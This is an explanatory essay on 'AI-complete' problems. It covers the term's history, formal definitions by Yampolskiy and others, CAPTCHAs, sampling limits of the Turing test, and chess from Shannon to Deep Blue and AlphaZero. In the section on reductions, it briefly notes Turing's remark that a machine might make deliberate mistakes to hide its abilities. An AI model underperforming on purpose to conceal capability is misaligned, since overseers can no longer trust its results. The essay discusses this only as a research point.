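# AI-complete problems and the claim that one capability unlocks the rest

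## What "AI-complete" means and what the claim promises

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a problem *AI-complete* when they believe that fully solving it would take human-level general intelligence. The term dates from the 1980s, but the habit of treating one problem as the core of the field is older. At different times that problem was chess, conversation or understanding language, and people always expected that a machine that solved it would have, or would soon have, the rest of a mind's abilities.

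General intelligence is the ability to do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. In a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A program that can only play one game does not have it, even if it beats every human player. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it answers questions and follows instructions. An AI agent is a system that works toward a goal over many steps, for instance by running code, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. Agents are now usually built around a language model.

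### Where the word came from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete". Mallery (1988) explains in a footnote to *Thinking About Foreign Policy* that Montalvo based it on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation, to describe problems as hard as "making computers as intelligent as people". Mallery worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory and thanks Montalvo for conversations, so the credit is probably first-hand.

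Mallery asked whether AI could help the people who make foreign policy, and part of the answer depended on whether machines could read political texts. Programs of the day could count words to show what a speaker cared about, but not which side the speaker was on, because that requires understanding the sentences. Mallery wrote that understanding text was AI-complete, and that a full solution might therefore be quite distant. In the meantime, Mallery expected a series of better and better language programs, with people rewriting texts into a form the current program could handle and having less to rewrite each time. RELATUS, the system Mallery built with Gavan Duffy, had already processed more than a hundred pages of "literal and explicit" English.

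Erik Mueller had used the term a year earlier, in his 1987 dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, about a program that daydreams. In *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*, Mueller and Dyer (1985) had argued that daydreaming helps people rehearse plans, learn from failures and regulate their emotions. Their program, DAYDREAMER, generated imagined scenarios from a memory of experiences. In the dissertation, Mueller called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem" and added that if we could solve any one problem in AI, we could solve all the others.

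The idea came easily to people who built AI systems in that decade. Their best-known product was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a narrow subject. Mallery describes such programs as failing suddenly when a case falls outside the range their programmers foresaw, with no ability to detect that it has. Adding rules often made things worse, because the new rules interacted with the old ones in ways nobody had predicted. The programs also lacked common sense, which repeatedly hindered attempts to widen a narrow skill. People who had seen this could easily conclude that a wide enough skill needs all of intelligence.

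The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang that Eric Raymond edited, defines an *AI-complete* problem as one whose solution "presupposes" a solution to the "strong AI problem", the building of a human-level intelligence. Such a problem is, "in other words, just too hard". The entry gives two examples: the Vision Problem, which is to build a system that sees as well as a person, and the Natural Language Problem, which is to build one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to need, even though both may look like separate modules.

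That "so far" was followed by a date in brackets. The date was 1991 in the wording Yampolskiy quotes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), 1993 in a later edition of the Jargon File, and 2003 in a still later one, with almost no other changes. Editors could update the argument by changing the year because it was only a record of failures. Such a record is a fair reason to think a problem is hard, but a much weaker reason to think that only a general intelligence could solve it.

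### The analogy with NP-completeness

The analogy with NP-completeness implies more than difficulty. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. Here "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, a host with 200 guests might want to know whether there are 20 who all know one another. Checking a proposed group means asking about 190 pairs, but finding one by trial and error could mean going through more than 10^27 possible groups.

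Suppose the host wants twenty guests who are all strangers to one another. The host can list who knows whom, swap "knows" and "does not know" throughout, and use whatever method solved the original problem. Computer scientists call this kind of translation a reduction. It turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that an answer to the new instance also answers the old one.

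A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it by a quick translation of this kind. The guest problem is NP-complete, and so are many problems of scheduling, packing and route planning. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

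Montalvo's term implies this promise without the reductions that justify it for NP-complete problems. A scheduling problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem, so a solver for that problem can produce the schedule without understanding schedules, however the solver works. Nobody had a comparable procedure for turning a request to plan a dinner or comfort a friend into a question about the contents of a photograph. The belief that a machine that could see could also do those things rested on a guess about what seeing requires. Yampolskiy later tried to supply the missing reductions, using a formal definition of AI-completeness that excludes chess.

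Read literally, Mueller claimed that solving any one AI problem would solve all of them. This goes further than the analogy with NP allows. NP contains many easy problems whose solutions don't carry over to the rest; only solutions to the NP-complete problems do. Perhaps Mueller meant only the AI-complete problems.

NP-completeness also concerns methods that handle every instance of a problem. Mallery's report cites a 1985 proof by Chapman for the claim that planning toward several goals at once is NP-complete in its general form. People and governments plan anyway, and Mallery suggested that they do so by adapting plans that worked before. So the everyday instances of a problem can sometimes be solved with much less computation, even when the general problem is out of reach. The AI-complete label doesn't rule out the same for language or vision.

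### Two claims under one name

Calling a problem "AI-complete" can express two claims. The requirement claim is that no system can solve the problem without general intelligence. The unlocking claim is that a system that solves the problem can do everything else, or could with little further work.

Mallery made the requirement claim about language, saying that a full solution there "requires" a full solution to AI as a whole. The Jargon File's "presupposes" means the same thing. Mueller made the unlocking claim. *AI-Complete* (2012), a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, combines the two claims by describing solving the problem as "equivalent to" creating AGI. The entry adds that people mostly use the term to convey rough difficulty. Yampolskiy's list of candidates from the literature supports this, since it includes dreaming, working out which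 sense of a word a writer intended, and change management for biomedical ontologies.

The two claims are easy to confuse. Yampolskiy quotes Stuart Shapiro's 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge, and that therefore "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system". But the premise implies only that a machine that has mastered language has encyclopedic knowledge, not that it can also plan a week's work or learn a trade. The encyclopedia's case for vision depends on defining "interpreting" an image so broadly that it requires general intelligence. This makes the claim true by definition but useless as a prediction, because nobody would say a machine had solved vision until it could do everything else as well.

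The two claims are hard to distinguish when they are about a single finished machine. If solving the problem requires general intelligence, then any machine that solves it has general intelligence and can do the rest. The claims differ because "a short step" refers to how much more work the remaining abilities take once somebody has solved the problem.

If a laboratory built a program that transcribed speech as well as any person, in any accent and over any noise, but could do nothing else, the requirement claim for speech would be false. The unlocking claim would still be open. If the laboratory then trained the same learning method on photographs, and later on recordings of people at work, and within two years had a system that did most of what people do, speech would have unlocked the rest, even though the transcriber itself never had general intelligence. If the method worked only on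 sound, and vision took another fifteen years and an unrelated idea, the unlocking claim would be false too.

The requirement claim could also be true without a breakthrough in speech unlocking the other abilities. Engineers might achieve perfect transcription only after separately building knowledge of the world, reasoning and a sense of what speakers want. The machine that finally transcribed perfectly could do everything else too, but it could already do nearly all of that before its transcription was perfect. Solving speech would then come last, so it would not be a shortcut to the other abilities.

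### What would count against each claim

A single system that solves the problem but plainly cannot do much else that people do would refute a requirement claim. Defenders of the claim usually reply that the system has not really solved the problem. Sometimes they are right, since the claim concerns a full solution and "as well as a human" is a demanding standard. But if they raise the standard each time a machine meets it, no evidence can count against the claim. Machine translation was for years a stock example of an AI-complete problem, and language models now translate routinely. Whether the requirement claim has failed for translation depends on whether one asks for a serviceable version of a contract or the best possible version of a poem, and on how much else one thinks language models can do. Benchmarks help because they fix the tasks and the scoring in advance, but they test only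 what their makers include, and a system can do well on that sample without having solved the problem it stands for.

The claim that solving one AI-complete problem unlocks the rest would be weakened if, long after the solution, the other abilities had not arrived or had arrived only through separate methods and separate work. A "short step" of unspecified length can't be disproved, so a testable version of the claim must specify a period and roughly how much extra work is allowed.

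Evidence for the claim is also hard to interpret. Other abilities might follow quickly for reasons that have little to do with the solved problem, such as cheaper computing power or a surge in funding across the field. We could be more confident in crediting the solution if the same system, or at least the same method, also produced those abilities.

### Why the difference matters for forecasts

Suppose that present systems lack five abilities needed for general intelligence, and that a forecaster gives each one an even chance of arriving within five years. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them arrive in time is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If all five gaps result from a single missing capability, the abilities arrive together and the chance is 50 percent, even though the forecast for each ability is the same.

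If each gap has the same chance of closing in any given year, those odds imply an average wait of about 7 years if the five gaps share a single cause, and about 16 years for the last of them to close if they are unrelated.

If the gaps are unrelated, there is only a 3 percent chance that none of them closes in five years. A forecaster who holds this view should expect gradual progress, with two or three abilities arriving in that time, and should be surprised by a quiet stretch. If the gaps have a common cause, there is an even chance of five years without progress on any of them, followed at some point by progress on all. A forecaster who believes this should take little comfort from a quiet stretch.

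Real abilities probably lie somewhere between these extremes, sharing some causes and not others. If they share most of their causes, a forecaster can reasonably track one problem and ignore the rest. If they share fewer, the forecaster needs to estimate separately when each missing ability will arrive, and the overall forecast is the latest of those dates.

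## Attempts to define AI-completeness formally

To supply the missing reductions, Yampolskiy modelled a set of definitions closely on those of NP-completeness.

Attempts to define AI-completeness formally start from an imaginary device called a human oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question of a certain kind, and theorists use it to study what else they could compute if they had one. The human oracle takes a string of symbols and returns another string. Pictures and sounds count as strings because computers store them that way. The oracle can do whatever any human mind can do, so it plays chess as well as a world champion and translates Finnish as well as the best translator alive. Yampolskiy calls this version HumanBest and also describes HumanAverage, which returns the average human answer. The people inside the oracle may use a computer to display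 a picture, but not to work out the answer.

An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. The classes follow from that:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm (a quick one, in the sense used for NP) can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. People may or may not be able to solve it themselves.
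- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it quickly with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

The term "AI-easy" is misleading. Every AI problem is AI-easy, even understanding a novel, because an oracle for the problem itself is enough to solve it.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. People can give human replies, so the test is an AI problem. Any other AI problem can be turned into a Turing test by using its input as the judge's question and the human oracle's output as the answer the judge expects. Copying the input takes very little time, so every AI problem reduces quickly to the Turing test.

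### One reduction in full

Consider the problem of describing a photograph in one sentence. If the photograph has a thousand rows of a thousand pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel, the instance is a list of three million numbers. A short program writes a message to the machine explaining that these numbers give the colours of a picture, row by row, and asking what the picture shows. It then appends the list. Copying the list takes time roughly proportional to the number of pixels, which is well within polynomial time. The machine outputs that a dog is asleep on a red sofa, and the program, which contains no information about dogs, returns this sentence as the description.

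This works only if the test allows such messages. A person at a keyboard who received three million numbers would reply that they meant nothing, and so would a good imitation of that person. The human oracle has display software, so the contestants need it too.

The reduction shows that describing pictures is no harder than the Turing test. To show that describing pictures is AI-complete, we also have to reduce the Turing test to it, by turning any message from a judge into a picture. We could print the message and photograph the page. But if the judge asks how to comfort a friend who has lost a job, an accurate description is that the photograph shows a sheet of paper with that question on it, which doesn't answer the question. We could require a full description to answer any questions in the picture, but that would make conversation part of the definition of vision.

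Yampolskiy's reduction for speech has the same weakness. It uses text-to-speech software to read the judge's question aloud to an oracle that understands speech. If "understanding" means transcribing, the oracle only returns the text of the question. For the reduction to work, the oracle must also answer the question, which makes it a question-answering system that takes spoken input.

The proof for the Turing test avoids this difficulty because a judge may ask anything. The test therefore already contains every AI problem, and translating a problem into it only requires copying it out as a question. Reductions between NP-complete problems change the problem more, for example by turning a scheduling problem into a question about party guests.

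Even the copying proof has a gap, because HumanBest solves problems that only one living person can solve, while passing the Turing test takes only a convincing imitation of a person. If the judge asks for a proof that only three mathematicians in the world could find, the machine can say it has no idea, as almost anyone would. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, recall Turing's remark that a machine in the test would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away. A solver that hides its abilities can't be used as a step in solving other problems. The proof can be repaired by limiting AI problems to those an average person can solve, or by changing the test so that the judge demands the best human answer.

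Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. This argument depends on the size of the board. If boards can be any size and the length of games is capped, chess is hard enough that every problem in NP can be translated into it, including the search for short proofs of theorems. Even then, a task like comforting a friend could not be translated into chess, or into any other problem, because nobody can state it precisely enough.

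Yampolskiy classifies programming as AI-hard because we can ask for a program that answers a Turing test judge as an average person would. He does not classify it as AI-complete, because some assignments, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", may be beyond people. In 2012 no program could write software outside very restricted domains, but language models now do so routinely.

### Measuring a problem by the human help it needs

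Yampolskiy's definitions sort problems into classes, whereas Shahaf and Amir had earlier proposed something closer to a scale in *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007). Their model is a computer that can ask a human questions while it works. They measure a problem's difficulty by counting separately how much work the human and the machine do as the input grows. They wanted a way to measure progress in AI without a separate metric for each problem.

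Šekrst (2020) gives some of the ratings in *AI-Completeness*. Turning scanned pages into text probably needs a fixed amount of human help, however long the document, and a polynomial amount of machine work. For a Turing test of n sentences, the computer can pass each sentence to a person and send back the reply. If the person remembers the conversation, both human and machine work grow in proportion to n. If the computer has to resend the whole conversation each time, its work grows with the square of n, so a 40-sentence test requires it to send 820 sentences. The human work also grows with the square of n if we count the time the person spends reading.

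The pair records how much help the human gives but not what kind. In the simplest version of the model, the human answers any question in one step, so "Is this letter an e or a c?" counts the same as "What should I say to her?" The rating also depends on the best method found so far. If somebody writes a program that holds the conversation unaided, the human part falls to zero. The measure is a reasonable way to record how much of a task machines have taken over, but it doesn't show whether the rest needs general intelligence.

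### The CAPTCHA bet

In their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues put hard AI problems to practical use. A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. In the familiar kind, the user reads a distorted word. Websites use it to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts.

Von Ahn and colleagues define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability for each instance to come up, and a correct answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer with a stated accuracy. The problem is hard if no current program reaches a chosen accuracy within a chosen time and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. Hardness therefore depends partly on what researchers believe at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues saw no alternative, because nobody can prove that a program cannot pass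 a test that people pass. On a mechanistic view, they point out, the human brain is itself such a program.

Their definition does have one clear advantage over Yampolskiy's, which is that it includes a success rate. This lets them prove reductions for solvers that make mistakes. One of their designs, MATCHA, shows two images and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. A correct "no" leads to another round. Suppose a program passes with probability p. We can use it to identify a distorted image from a library of N originals, by comparing the image with every original and picking at random among those the program accepts. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that this succeeds with probability at least

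p / (1 + 2N(1 − p)).

With a thousand originals and a program that passes 99 percent of the time, the guarantee is only about 5 percent, because rare mistakes add up over a thousand comparisons. If the program passes 99.99 percent of the time, the guarantee rises to about 83 percent. Nearly perfect performance on one problem can therefore guarantee very little on another problem reduced to it.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes CAPTCHAs as a win-win because either a CAPTCHA remains unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

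Programs soon broke CAPTCHAs. By the time the paper appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written one that passed Yahoo's test about 80 percent of the time, and they regarded it as significant progress in recognising text. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a paper from Google, cites break rates of up to 60 percent for Hotmail's test. Šekrst describes a 2018 system that solved the CAPTCHAs of several sites with 100 percent accuracy, taking a twentieth of a second for each on an ordinary PC. Its neural network generated lookalike CAPTCHAs to make up for a shortage of real training examples.

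Spammers also got past CAPTCHAs without advancing AI. Yampolskiy notes that they hired low-paid workers in developing countries to solve them, or rewarded visitors to other sites with pornographic images for doing so.

The bet succeeded in the narrow sense that machines learned to read distorted text. General intelligence did not follow, and von Ahn and colleagues had never said it would. They were cautious even about smaller gains, noting that there was no proof that a program that passed Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways. They also ruled out any CAPTCHA that depended on a secret collection of texts, because an attacker who obtained the collection could pass without advancing the field.

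### Every question, or a sample of them

Yampolskiy's reductions assume a solver that answers every question correctly, but a real test samples only a few questions. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how much a sample can show. Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them. A machine without the capacity then has a chance of passing below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 draws and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

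Shieber uses this to answer the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. The number of possible conversations grows so fast with their length that storing replies for every one-minute conversation would take more memory than the universe can hold. A machine that does well on random questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

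This result is strong if the judge draws at random from all possible questions, but nobody has a list of all possible questions. Judges ask whatever occurs to them, and benchmark makers include questions they can mark. Shieber mentions the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program was built to handle, so the transcript looks like a pass.

Even with perfect sampling, a machine could answer 99 percent of all questions correctly and fail every question about pictures, if those made up less than 1 percent of the total. The photograph reduction relies entirely on questions about pictures. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the machine can solve every problem that reduces to the test.

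When a person answers a few questions about a concept correctly, we often infer that they understand it, and we are usually right. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why formally. It defines a keystone as a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A keystone works because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and the questions are chosen to catch those misunderstandings. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in other ways, it can answer the whole keystone correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

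Šekrst describes a 2015 set of practice tasks meant as a step towards AI-complete question answering. Programs called memory networks scored above 95 percent on most of them, but could not answer questions that depended on more than two supporting facts, because they performed at most two look-up steps. The design did well on most of the tasks even though no reduction from general intelligence would have led anyone to it.

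### No proofs of hardness

An NP-complete problem has precisely defined instances, and a reduction to it must map yes-instances to yes-instances and no-instances to no-instances, as *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) sets out. To prove a similar result about describing photographs, we would first have to define which sentences are correct for each possible photograph.

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from examples is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof allows the link between situations and human responses to follow any pattern that a computer can quickly generate examples of, although real behaviour is far more structured. The same reasoning would show that no program can learn to label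 the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, though programs were already doing this well in 2012. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Guerzhoy's objection leaves open whether learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

Šekrst argues that even an efficient solution to an AI-complete problem need not amount to general intelligence. Part of the argument is that a computer might produce all the right answers by manipulating symbols and still understand nothing. Šekrst would call such a computer "weak AI" and leave the remaining questions to philosophers. This objection doesn't limit what the machine can do, so it doesn't count against general intelligence defined as a range of abilities.

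Šekrst's remarks on approximation matter more here. People find good routes through a set of cities without finding the shortest one, a problem whose yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Neural networks train well enough in practice, although finding the best weights for even a tiny one is NP-hard. Programs tuned to a particular problem often beat general ones. A laboratory could therefore solve an AI-complete problem well enough for any practical purpose with a method that is useless on other problems. Reductions would not extend the method to those problems, because they preserve exact answers but often ruin approximate ones, even among NP-complete problems.

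Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, defines the term without using reductions between solvers. A problem is AI-complete if the methods used to build a solver for it can also be used to build a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence, which is close to the unlocking claim. Tic-tac-toe does not qualify, because the known method for building a perfect player gives no clue about how to do original mathematics. Chow's candidates were writing great novels and doing first-rate mathematics, and AI systems now produce first-rate mathematics. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that nobody can define a great novel and suggested bestsellers instead. He also said that if any existing game qualified, it was Go. Chow doubted that any game people can play would qualify. Under this definition, the only way to settle such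 a disagreement is to solve the problem and then try the same methods on other problems.

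## Chess as the supposed core of intelligence

Chess was the first candidate for the core of intelligence to be fully tested. Researchers proposed it around 1950, a machine beat the world champion in 1997, and there has been plenty of time since then to see what else the winning methods could do.

### Why researchers chose chess

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives four reasons for starting with chess. The rules and the goal are exact. The problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. The squares and pieces are discrete, which suits a digital computer. People generally believe that skilful play requires thinking, so a good program would force us either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

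Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, hoped that solving chess would act as a "wedge" for more important problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages, making logical deductions and orchestrating a melody. This is a modest version of the claim that one capability unlocks the rest. It concerns the methods used to solve chess, and Shannon did not say that a chess machine would itself have general intelligence.

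Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", which Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). But Newell and Simon attached the condition that the program should find good moves by simulating human thought, as Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence* (2011).

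Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. In 1968, just after that deadline passed, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in the next ten years. He won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

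Bostrom lists the abilities that people thought a machine would need to play chess at grandmaster level: learning abstract concepts, thinking cleverly about strategy, making flexible plans, drawing ingenious deductions and perhaps modelling the opponent's mind. He calls the assumption "perhaps not unreasonable", and evidence from human players supported it. Shannon describes an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. In one case, a master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. A player who finds a strong move after considering so few positions must be very good at choosing which ones to consider, and it was natural to suppose that the intelligence lay in this choice.

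In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest claim that beating everyone at chess would require general intelligence. He speculated that no program that only played chess would ever do it, and that a program that could might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", that is, to step back from a task and think about it from outside, and that a program with this ability could not be limited to chess.

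### How a program chooses a move

A chess program needs a way to score a position. Shannon's version counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. If White has an extra knight and six more legal moves, and Black has two extra pawns, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.6, or 1.6 in White's favour. The score is crude, and the program makes up for this by looking ahead.

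Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −2, +9, +4 | −2 |
| C | +2, 0, +6 | 0 |

B is worth −2, because Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. A beginner who plays B is hoping for the reply that loses Black's queen. Following the minimax rule, the program takes the minimum of each row, then picks the row with the largest minimum, which is A. To look further ahead, it builds a deeper tree, scores the positions at the far end and works back to the current position, taking minima where Black moves and maxima where White does.

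Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while scoring fewer positions. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that White can count on +1. The first reply to B scores −2, so Black can hold White to −2 or worse. B therefore can't beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which doesn't rule C out, but the second scores 0, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine.

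The saving grows quickly with depth. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for both sides means scoring 729 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 54,000 if the program always tries the best move first. Real programs can only estimate which move is best, but they get much of the benefit by trying captures and checks first.

Shannon called an exhaustive search to a fixed depth a "type A" strategy and expected it to be "both slow and a weak player", taking more than 16 minutes a move even on an optimistic estimate of computer speed. He preferred "type B", which would follow only the promising lines, as a master does. But he also warned against modelling the machine too closely on human players. Because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, he thought they should use more "brutal calculation" than people do.

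Nothing in minimax corresponds to the abilities on Bostrom's list. When a program gives up its queen to force checkmate four moves later, it chooses the move because that branch of the tree ends in a large number, however daring and far-sighted the play looks. Its only model of the opponent is the assumption that Black will pick the move leading to the smallest number. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the program scores the position as a queen ahead, so programmers make it search until the captures are over. It still can't detect a disaster one move beyond the end of the search.

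### Deep Blue and the requirement claim

IBM's Deep Blue was a minimax program running on hundreds of custom chess chips. It first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, winning the first game but losing the match 4–2. IBM then hired more grandmasters as advisers and improved how the program scored positions. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, it examined 200 million positions per second. At that speed, it needed less than a millionth of a second to examine as many positions as de Groot's master had.

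*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis wrote between Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue, lists questions about chess that Deep Blue could not answer, such as what checkmate is and whether a bishop now on a black square will ever be on a white one. All it could do, Davis wrote, was "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back, working out where the machine was weak and steering play there. Kasparov lost the rematch, so chess no longer supported that argument. Davis's broader point that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't is still true, but we can no longer use it to predict who will win at chess.

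The claim that strong chess requires general intelligence failed because a special-purpose program could play well without it. Such a program, as Bostrom puts it, "plays chess; it can do no other". People may well use general abilities when they play, but it was a mistake to infer that any strong player must use them.

Deep Blue did not choose its moves for human reasons, so one could object that it was not the machine Newell and Simon had in mind. But their sentence then becomes a claim about simulating human thought, and chess matters very little to it. The 1997 match was close, but Kasparov wrote in 2010 that a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

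Human strategic understanding remained useful for a while, even though machines could already reach championship level without it. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that a strong player with a weak laptop could beat a chess supercomputer playing alone, and that two amateurs running three computers won the event.

Shannon's hope that chess would provide a way into other problems was also largely disappointed. Machine translation did become useful, but Bostrom describes the systems of 2014 as learning statistical patterns from texts in two languages, a method unrelated to searching a tree of moves. Progress in chess did not quickly carry over even to Go. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, said that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves (quoted in the Chessprogramming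 wiki's *Herbert Simon*). Go has far more legal moves per turn, and fourteen years after Deep Blue's win the best Go programs were still only strong amateurs. Seeing and moving about, which few people had considered intellectual, proved harder than either game. IBM credits Deep Blue with advances in financial modelling and drug development, but those fields mainly adopted its fast parallel computing.

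### Whether chess led the field astray

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess steered AI researchers towards brute-force search, just as the choice of fruit flies favoured some kinds of genetics over others.

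Minimax was simple to program (one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory), hard to break by tinkering, and improved whenever somebody built a faster computer. Chess already had ratings, tournaments and many recorded games, so the improvement was public and measurable at a time when there was little comparable evidence of progress in language or reasoning. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned type B, and with it the aim of learning about human thought. McCarthy complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

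Ensmenger's argument is convincing for computer chess but weaker for AI as a whole. The big investments of the 1980s went into expert systems, whose hand-written rules Ensmenger contrasts with minimax. That is hard to explain if the prestige of chess set the direction of the whole field.

In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave computer chess the "second act" that Ensmenger had said the fruit fly had and chess lacked. AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and played millions of games against itself. It used the results to train a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The network then guided a much more selective search than conventional programs used, which made AlphaZero close to the type B player that Shannon had wanted. The same learning method produced world-beating players of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese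 relative of chess. In a hundred-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero supports a limited version of the unlocking claim, since one method worked for three games with little change. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go or do anything outside board games. The method also needed exact rules, so that the program could practise against itself, and a clear result at the end of every game. A rent negotiation, for example, has neither. The method grew out of work on Go, which lends some support to Ensmenger's suggestion that a different choice of game would have sent research in a different direction.

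### Fair revision and moving the goalposts

Bostrom attributes to McCarthy the complaint that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." People now call this the AI effect. It matches the second half of Shannon's prediction, since most people responded to a good chess program by narrowing their concept of thinking. But McCarthy can't have thought every such change was unfair, because he was unimpressed by Deep Blue himself.

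Hofstadter changed his mind early. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he added, but one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, also used flight as a comparison in a 1997 newspaper article, but reached the opposite conclusion. In a passage quoted in Afflictor's blog post *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think Is Like Saying An Airplane*, he likened people who denied that the machine thinks to people who deny that planes fly. Hofstadter had compared flying to playing chess, but McDermott compared it to thinking itself, which a machine could therefore do in its own way. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* sided with Hofstadter, giving Deep Blue no more of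 a mind than a flowerpot. They all agreed on what the machine did, but not on whether to call it thinking. A forecaster can set that disagreement aside and ask what winning at chess tells us about the machine's other abilities.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1 in 100 chess programs has general intelligence and that such a program has a 90 percent chance of reaching champion level. If a narrow program has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, then a program that reaches champion level has about a 90 percent chance of having general intelligence. Now suppose we learn about minimax and fast chips, and raise the narrow program's chance to 50 percent. The probability that a champion-level program has general intelligence then falls to about 2 percent. It is fair to lower one's estimate of chess as evidence of general intelligence in this way, because the change follows from a discovery about how a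 machine can play. Davis's questions give a second, independent reason to lower it, since any human beginner could answer them.

People move the goalposts when they lower their estimate of how much intelligence a task requires only because a machine has done it, without learning how the machine did it or testing what else it can do. They also move the goalposts when they drop the failed example but remain as confident about others. In 1996 Hofstadter said that chess had turned out to be less lofty than music and literature, which he said need a soul. He was honest to concede the point about chess, but he then made the same sort of claim about music and literature, and having been wrong about chess was a reason to hold it less firmly.

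We could discount Deep Blue's victory as evidence of general intelligence because we knew its narrow method and could see that it would not extend to other tasks. That reasoning does not apply to a single system that plays chess, translates contracts and proves theorems, even if somebody could have written a narrow program for each task.

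## The Turing test as a test of everything at once

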